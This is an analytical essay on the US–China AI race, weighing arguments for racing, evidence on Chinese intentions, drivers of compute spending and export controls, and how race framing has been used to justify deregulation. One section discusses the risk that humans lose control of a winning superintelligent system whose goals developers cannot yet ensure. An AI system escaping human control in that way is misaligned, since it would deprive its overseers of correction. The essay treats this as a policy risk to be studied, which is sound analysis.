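In a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that an AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have such an AI first, that the country could build it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing would still be the best choice after rivals had reacted. Mateusz's doubts are mainly about the third claim. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is an awkward case for Aschenbrenner, because its army collapsed in 100 hours in 1991 but the country later proved hard to remake.

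The second objection is that leads in AI do not last. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Arbel and Tokson conclude that there is no finish line. To win for good, a country would have to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and they think anyone who wants this should say so openly.

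They acknowledge exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. The leaders in these technologies have stayed ahead for decades because the technologies depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to copy. A lead in compute, which requires chips and power stations, may likewise last longer than a lead in algorithms.

Aschenbrenner could accept most of this. He also believes that secrets leak, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down, and he argues that in an intelligence explosion a lead of only months might be enough. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.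 If they are right, short leads may come to matter more, but it also matters more whether anyone controls the leading system.

### Three dangers of racing

The first danger in Rendall and colleagues' account is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, so a government that starts one risks coming second.

The second danger is war. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Futerman that Mateusz summarises, uses this risk to argue against racing. If superintelligence would be decisive and governments know it, a state that is behind has strong reason to attack before the leading state finishes building it.

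Rendall and colleagues think officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over its data centres. An attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Defense One states that arms races make war more likely and more violent, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds no reliable link, because the effect depends on the rivalry behind the race, whether attackers have the advantage, and whether the build-up is reciprocal.

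The third danger, which earlier arms races did not pose, is that humans could lose control of the winning system. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that a very capable AI pursues the goals they intend. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would take time and money away from solving this problem and make it harder to cooperate on it. If several groups are building such systems and disagree about what is safe, the least cautious group may decide for everyone.

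Deadlines can lead developers to skip tests. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. However, this deadline came from a funding timetable and had nothing to do with a foreign rival.

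Aschenbrenner also fears loss of control, but concludes that only a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on the leading state choosing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. It also depends on China accepting an American monopoly without a fight.

### Does China want to race?

In the autumn of 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least from its public statements and behavior. They also did not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the level of the nuclear arms race. They noted that the United States had not raced consistently either, since it had repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

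Rendall and colleagues draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They write that some of those actors probably believe the story, but that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. It also quotes an account of private conversations in which senior Biden officials were determined above all to keep China from getting ahead. This suggests that Washington reacts strongly to Chinese progress (a high k in Richardson's model), but it provides little evidence of how strongly Beijing reacts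 to American progress (l).

The case that China is not racing to build AGI rests mostly on a lack of evidence that it is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found nothing in its report to support a commissioner's claim that China was racing to do the same, and argued that the commission's failure to find evidence is fairly convincing evidence that China is not. His argument holds only if the commission looked hard and a race would have left evidence to find. A government that had decided to race might well keep quiet about it, and official statements from 2017 are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

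Mateusz concluded in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was mainly interested in particular applications of AI, and that AI was one priority among many. By contrast, *The three main doctrines* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both are consistent with China taking AI very seriously, but neither shows that it is aiming for superintelligence.

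Some who take the race seriously argue that it does not depend on China wanting superintelligence. A country that only wants the leading AI industry will still build data centres, and its rivals may still respond. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two real and barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself had earlier allowed for something similar in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned about the rhetoric of a race but also said that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. This milder rivalry probably exists. It gives governments a reason to support their own companies, but a much weaker reason to take risks with safety.

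The remaining dispute is over what would make China start racing in earnest. Arbel and Tokson think American talk of a race could be the cause, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other and so seems to confirm that the race is real. Aschenbrenner thinks AI itself would be the cause, because Beijing will notice the improving systems and growing investment regardless of what Washington says. American restraint might prevent a race if Arbel and Tokson are right, but would only give away a lead if Aschenbrenner is. Two years after his essay, American spending and race talk have both grown enormously, but in Rendall and colleagues' view neither has yet produced the Chinese response that both sides predict.

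## Does rivalry between states drive the growth of compute?

American spending on compute and American talk of a race with China have grown together, but that does not show that either caused the other. A technology company might build data centres because its government wants to stay ahead of another country, because its competitors are building, because customers are waiting for capacity, or because investors reward growth.

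| Main cause | Who would pay | What spending would follow | What would slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between states | Governments, or companies with heavy public support | The rival country's progress | A truce between the countries |
| Competition between companies | Companies, even at a loss | Other companies' spending, whatever their nationality | A rule or pause that binds all of them |
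| Customer demand | Companies, out of sales | Orders and prices | Idle chips and falling rents |
| Investors' expectations | Lenders and shareholders | Share prices and the cost of borrowing | A market slump |

The causes overlap, since a company with many customers will also find investors. Cases where one cause is present and another is missing are the most informative.

### Companies, customers and investors

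Governments used to own the largest machines. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each.

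The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so a fuller count would probably show an even larger private share. Pilz and co-authors also classify a private project as mixed if a government paid more than a quarter of its cost, so the 80% private share should not include many heavily subsidised machines.

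They attribute the change to money. Products such as GitHub's Copilot, which helps programmers write code, showed that AI could sell. That attracted investment, which paid for larger machines and better models, and these brought in more users. This cycle could continue without any foreign rival. But knowing who owns the machines doesn't tell us why they were built, because a company may build partly to please a government that controls its permits and contracts.

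Customers are paying for much of the new capacity. They spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, Microsoft Azure's 48% and Google Cloud's 103%, although Google's figure includes systems it sold to other data-centre operators. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

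Current sales of AI cloud services do not cover what the largest technology companies are investing, however. Synergy attributes about a third of the cloud market, or some $56 billion for the quarter, to AI-specific services. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the same three months, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of that money paid for things other than AI, and some of the capacity serves the companies' own products. Even so, they are clearly building for revenue they expect later. Some of their cloud customers are AI developers spending investors' money, so part of the apparent customer demand reflects investors' optimism.

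Investors make the building possible, but they don't seem to set its pace. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Amazon's fell about 7% on the day it repeated its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026. Its free cash flow had fallen in a year from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Neither company cut its spending plan when it reported. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A few days of falling share prices are weak evidence, though, and a long slump could still stop the building.

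Competition between companies helps explain why they build ahead of their orders. All four raised their spending plans between January and July 2026. Shared demand could explain the increases at three of them, but Synergy does not name Meta among the cloud sellers, so Meta presumably builds mainly for its own products. It still plans to spend $135–145 billion this year, and one obvious reason is fear that its users will prefer another company's AI.

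Most of Meta's potential rivals are American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies would still compete with one another if the United States reached a truce with China.

Much of this compute is also used for purposes other than the race to superintelligence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, when 12 to 16 million were running worldwide. If governments' wish to reach superintelligence first were the main cause of the growth in compute, the leading developers would probably have a larger share.

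### Private and public money

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call the push for AI "market-driven", but their examples of the arms race mix state funds with company budgets. The state funds are small compared with the company budgets. The company totals below are Goldman Sachs projections that Heffernan (2026) cites in *United States vs China*.

| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $764 billion | 2026 |
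| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | $102 billion | 2026 |
| Innovation fund of the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | $11 billion | Whole fund |
| China's national AI industry fund | $8 billion | Whole fund |
| EU and member states, for AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Several years |

The EU programme has changed since Bakhtiarifard and colleagues listed it at €20 billion. The call for tenders that the European Commission opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of European and national money, and the Commission hopes companies will add €20 billion (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at only about €1 billion. At about $2.3 billion a day, the four American companies in Fitzgerald's count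 spend the equivalent of the entire public offer in less than a week.

If Europe and China had emptied all three public funds in 2026, they would have spent about $30 billion, less than 4% of what Goldman expected from the nine companies. This leaves out tax breaks, cheap loans and the money that Gulf governments invest in AI abroad. It also leaves out much of the public money in China, where government "guidance funds" invest alongside private ones and state-owned telephone companies sell cloud computing. But even three times as much public money would be only about a tenth of the companies' expected spending.

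### What governments add

The European gigafactories come close to a natural experiment because the state wants them even though customers may not. The Commission wants up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. Its main motive is to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, who provide over 80% of its key digital products and services.

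By October nobody had bid for the EU's AI gigafactories, so the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The organisers have since extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists a deadline of 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites.

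Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports doubts among applicants and industry experts. The experts' main worry was that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender calls for capacity split equally between training and use, but the experts estimate that demand is about 30% training and 70% use. Public money would also go only towards the chips, leaving companies to pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

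The lack of early bids does not prove that the scheme has failed, since bidders often wait until the last days. Several groups are preparing offers, including one led by the Nordic telephone company Telia with Nokia, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics. In the United States, by contrast, companies are spending far more without such a tender.

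Even if all seven sites open, they will add little to the world total. At the minimum size, they would hold 600,000 chips. If each chip did the work of five H100s, that would be 3 million H100-equivalents, mostly arriving in 2028 or later. The world stock was already about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and is growing fast.

Other sovereign AI programmes are also a modest source of demand. Pilz and co-authors list projects in France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and judge most of them small compared with the leading American machines. Such programmes are not always a response to a rival. European governments mostly want to depend less on American companies, but *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia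 and Qualcomm, which would supply the hardware.

Great-power rivalry is easier to see in Egypt. The Chinese company Huawei, Nvidia's main competitor in China, bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and the United States rushed to make a counteroffer, NDTV reported in September 2026. Whoever wins, Egypt may get larger or cheaper data centres than it would have without the rivalry. Similar cases may exist in other countries that both powers want as partners.

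Governments can also help by buying compute. Eighteen EU countries have agreed to jointly buy time on the gigafactories. In the United States, however, the 2020 defence budget included $5 billion for AI research and development, which would have to have grown tenfold to match one-fourth of what the four companies invested in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names three users of the world's largest AI data centre, all of them companies: Anthropic, the coding-tool maker Cursor, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips.

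Faster permits and grid connections could matter more than money, because American developers have plenty of cash but struggle to get electricity. This help costs the government little, so it would hardly show up in the budget. Pilz and co-authors mention that the US government began programmes to support very large data-centre campuses in 2025. Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, argues that Washington should go much further and use its powers over permits, grid connections and nuclear finance, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. This argument is about what rivalry should lead the government to do, so it doesn't show how many months federal help has already saved. The builders of Colossus 2 found a shortcut of their own by installing gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi,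 possibly to get approval sooner.

China's government plans more directly. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme aims to raise national computing capacity, and planners set a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) for 2025, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). State funding also helps SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, absorb the cost of its many faulty chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

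### Export controls

American export controls have had a clearer effect on compute than any other measure governments have taken in the name of rivalry. Since October 2022, the United States has banned or required licenses for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

The controls give China a reason to build its own chips, and by early 2025 Rhodium Group thought Washington had accepted this as a drawback of the policy. According to American Affairs (2026), Beijing's top industrial priority is to switch to domestic chip-making equipment immediately. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. SMIC, which makes the chips, aims to increase its most advanced output fivefold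 in two years. In September Huawei said it could not meet demand even inside China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware).

Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. China has also avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which the Trump administration is willing to sell, so that its own industry can develop.

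So far, all this has given China more chip factories but probably less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The 1% estimate is based on Nvidia having 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and getting about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, a combined advantage of about 100 to 1.

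Imports would have filled the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council wants to keep the controls, so it has reason to emphasize how much they restrict China. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* supports the same conclusion, since it expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

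China still gets many American chips despite export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. Counting all these routes, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. China's compute would nearly double in a year, but the world's stock has recently been growing faster.

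The effect of export controls on the world's total compute is harder to judge. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that isn't sold to China is probably sold elsewhere, and the total stays the same. In the longer run, the controls may leave the world with two complete chip industries where it might have had one, and probably more capacity to make chips.

### The Horinger data centre

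In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for a large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that is part of the East Data, West Computing programme. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs to work out how much heat it could remove, and so how much electricity the buildings could use. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They compared the result with the size of the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

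Huawei Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The figures below come from Epoch AI's pages on the two sites, and the last two rows show power and cost per unit of compute.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2,100 watts | 850 watts |
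| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger is a poor measure of China's total compute. It holds less than 2% of the compute that the Institute for Progress thinks is available to China, and Huawei is building another large campus at Wuhu. National figures show a smaller but still wide gap. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

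The United States and China are far apart in compute, and Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade. Their AI models are much closer. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China and the rich democracies as equal in AI models, while the democracies dominate chips and cloud computing and China leads in energy. The Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind.

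A lead of this size is evidence against rivalry as the main cause of American building. If American companies were building mainly to keep ahead of China, they could ease off, but they spent 84% more than a year earlier. Someone who believes in the race would answer that the lead can never be too large. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for democracies to keep it "as large as possible" even while urging developers to slow down. That may be sound strategy, but a country that wants as much compute as it can get, whatever its rival has, is not reacting to the rival's stock. In Richardson's equations, this motive belongs in the constant term g, along with commercial demand.

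Each unit of compute at Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as at Colossus 2. A policy that keeps efficient chips out of China therefore reduces Chinese computing but makes the computing that remains less energy-efficient, in a country whose data centres rely heavily on coal.

### How the two races feed each other

Bharath Reddy, of the Takshashila Institution in India, describes the same trap at two levels in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express). A company that delays a product for safety may lose ground to competitors, and a government that restrains its companies may lose ground to another country. Companies that wanted to slow down together would need a government to enforce their agreement, but governments are reluctant to do so because they fear falling behind the other country.

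Companies also influence governments. Better models from American companies alarm Beijing, and a cheap Chinese model such as DeepSeek's alarms Washington, although the developers may only have wanted customers. Companies also have reason to mention China when they want government help. In November 2025, when the industry was asking whether China was pulling ahead, OpenAI raised and then disowned the idea of a government "backstop", a public guarantee for its borrowing. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) covers the episode.

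Government policies change what is profitable. US export controls and Beijing's own rules have given Huawei customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek designed its V4 model around Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia. Chinese cloud companies then rushed to order the chips, whose price rose by about 20%. Huawei and SMIC now have a commercial reason to expand, which would remain even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

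### How much does rivalry explain?

If Washington and Beijing had been on good terms since 2022, American companies would still have had ChatGPT, a booming cloud business and competition from one another, so they would probably have built almost as much compute. China would have bought more Nvidia chips and had more compute, and Huawei would have sold fewer chips. Europe might still be planning its gigafactories, because its concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. Some American sites might have waited longer for power.

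Spending is growing about 70% a year and computing per dollar about 30%, so on a logarithmic scale better chips account for roughly a third of the growth in compute and higher spending for the rest. Companies would want better chips even without rivalry between states, so rivalry mainly affects the spending. If spending had grown 60% a year without it, the doubling time for new compute would be about 11.4 months instead of 10.5. If rivalry were behind half of the growth in spending, which seems far too much on this evidence, the doubling time would be about 15 months, and compute would still grow by three quarters every year.

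The commercial causes are harder to separate from one another. Customer demand is probably the largest, because sales are rising quickly and capacity is short. Companies invest several times what AI services bring in today because they are competing with one another, and they can afford to because of investors' expectations. Rivalry between states looks like a minor cause of the growth in the United States and a larger one in China, where it has limited compute but increased chip production. Its biggest effect may be to make governments unwilling to restrain their companies, which removes one of the few things that could stop them.

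Better data could overturn parts of this analysis. Cloud companies do not publish how much of their revenue comes from governments, or from AI developers spending investors' money. American officials do not know who uses many of the chips that Chinese companies rent, which is why ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for cloud providers to identify their customers. A full count of public support would have to include military contracts, Chinese guidance funds and the months saved by special permits.

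The most direct evidence would be the timing of spending decisions. Companies revise their spending plans every quarter, so a researcher could check whether the plans rise more after a Chinese advance, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025, or after a launch by an American competitor. If rivalry between states drives spending, the plans should rise more after the Chinese advance. Since a cheap Chinese model also threatens American companies' sales, the researcher would also have to check whether companies that do not compete with it spent more.

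## How does arms-race framing shape policy?

Rivalry between countries seems to explain little of what American companies spend on compute, but it may explain much more about the rules those companies face. When a county decides whether a data centre may run gas turbines near a residential street, officials normally weigh noise, air pollution and electricity prices against jobs and tax revenue. Once somebody describes the project as part of a race with China, the goal becomes keeping a lead, and time spent on hearings looks like a delay that helps a rival. The framing also changes who decides, because county officials know about noise and air quality, but security officials and the companies have a much stronger claim to know who is winning.

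Arms-race framing makes a limit on compute especially hard to defend. People can agree that a certain amount of electricity is enough, but no lead is obviously large enough when the rival may be catching up.

### What American officials have used the frame to justify

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the idea most plainly when it proposed a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the top priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. This would have given the Pentagon and a few large firms a great deal of control over scarce equipment.

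President Trump used arms-race framing mainly to remove rules. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most capable systems share safety test results with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Both presidents cited national security to justify their policies.

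In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that month, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The ban covered laws on AI models and automated decisions more than laws on land or power plants. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

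The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" on its cover, applied the frame to data centres, energy and environmental review. The White House contrasted an American grid that had stagnated since the 1970s with China's rapid construction. It proposed new exemptions for data centres under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It also proposed opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and exploring a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. Some of this might be good policy without any race, since slow reviews delay wind farms and power lines too. But the plan argued for speed on the grounds that China was building faster, which is a reason to prefer a wind farm to a gas plant only if the wind farm is quicker to build.

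Officials have continued to use this framing. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". His department manages much of the federal land where developers want to build.

### An order delayed, then signed

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order under which AI companies could voluntarily give federal agencies their most advanced models 14 to 90 days before public release. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that banks and other institutions had grown worried about how well new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, could find weaknesses in software.

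Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order a few hours before the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had pushed him to do so, according to a Semafor story cited in Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). Twelve days later he signed an order that asks companies for up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). His appeal to the race with China may have shortened the review, but it did not prevent one.

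Trump used the frame more bluntly in September, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He added that winning would help to deal with the risks, and gave no details of any new rules. He also still supported data centres, although politicians in both parties were backing away from them and many communities were trying to block them. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails" but also held that America must not lose its edge over China.

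### Europe and China

European governments talk less about beating China and more about catching up. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI and at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also promised simpler permits for data centres that use resources efficiently. That condition differs notably from the American plan, but it doesn't limit how many data centres companies can build.

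In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) list major European AI initiatives by date to show how priorities changed. In 2023 and 2024 most concerned safety and governance, including the Bletchley Park summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Act. In 2025 most concerned growth. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and delayed its AI bill, and in November the European Commission proposed easing the AI Act, 15 months after it entered into force. Powell and Jung call the shift "understandable", given geopolitical competition and Europe's dependence on foreign companies, but they object that governments now measure success by investment and have hardly asked what the extra AI is for.

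China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to master high-end chips and basic software, making the race an argument for self-reliance. Regulators may also have loosened some rules because of the race. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launch. The final version dropped blanket licensing but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values".

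Abiri sees the American pattern in China too, writing that party leaders present AI as a contest for national survival. The speeches he quotes are milder, and in his, Xi also warned of "unprecedented" risks. Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives because its deliberations are secret. Whelan (2026), in *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*, reports that Premier Li Qiang has used the opposite frame in public, warning that AI must not become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

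### Who promotes the frame?

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) found that the "beat China" message came largely from the AI industry. The fullest account is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on a paper its author co-wrote, *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, 2026). American alarm dates from China's 2017 AI plan, and companies soon used it for their own ends. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

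Companies have since attached the race to very different requests.

| Company | What it has sought in the name of competition with China |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data, relief from state laws |
| Google | A federal law that overrides state rules on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports, more energy for data centres, government testing of powerful models |
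| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports |
| Meta, through a group it funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger military budget for AI |

OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal. Anthropic told the government that failing to meet the industry's energy needs could drive American developers overseas. Nvidia and Anthropic both claim to want an American victory, yet they disagree completely about whether to sell China chips. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls the race "America's to lose" and warns that heavy-handed attempts to slow China are likely to backfire. Because arms-race framing can support both sides of the main policy dispute, it gives officials little guidance and mostly makes whatever its user already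 wanted seem more important.

Many of these people would profit from the policies they recommend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* called for a vast build-out of chips and power plants, started a hedge fund that invests in them and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that it believes would help China. Self-interest does not make a claim false, and the Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for several of the research groups that helped make the race with China a concern of the Biden administration.

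Arms-race framing predates generative AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes companies invoking the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to argue for public funding of large-scale AI. More recently, the institute has become concerned about the merging of economic and security goals, which its researchers think benefits companies more because it brings them active government support as well as fewer rules.

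### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that national security matters but questions whether deregulation provides it. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe the belief that each extra month of speed benefits national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight. A state that believes this will try to win the race before writing the rules. The belief is reasonable only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies enough to matter, and if being first makes a state safer even when it develops AI with few safeguards.

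Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on the site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores on exams like these converge partly because they cannot go above 100%, so two models that both do well may still differ on harder work.

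Newer estimates of the gap, from the Asia Society and the Institute for Progress, range from two to six and a half months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data from the measurement company Larridin indicating that several Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at about a fifth of the cost of American models. American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. On the whole, Abiri's first objection has held up well for models.

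Abiri put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, and Epoch AI's more recent count puts it at about seven to one. A White House report cited by Kumari gives the United States 74% of the world's compute. The distinction between models and compute matters for policy because Abiri is mainly concerned with safety oversight, whereas the race argument for faster permits and weaker environmental review is about compute. A defender of the Action Plan could accept all his figures on models and still argue that data centres provide the one lasting lead. But a sevenfold lead in compute has so far produced a lead of only months in models, which weakens that reply.

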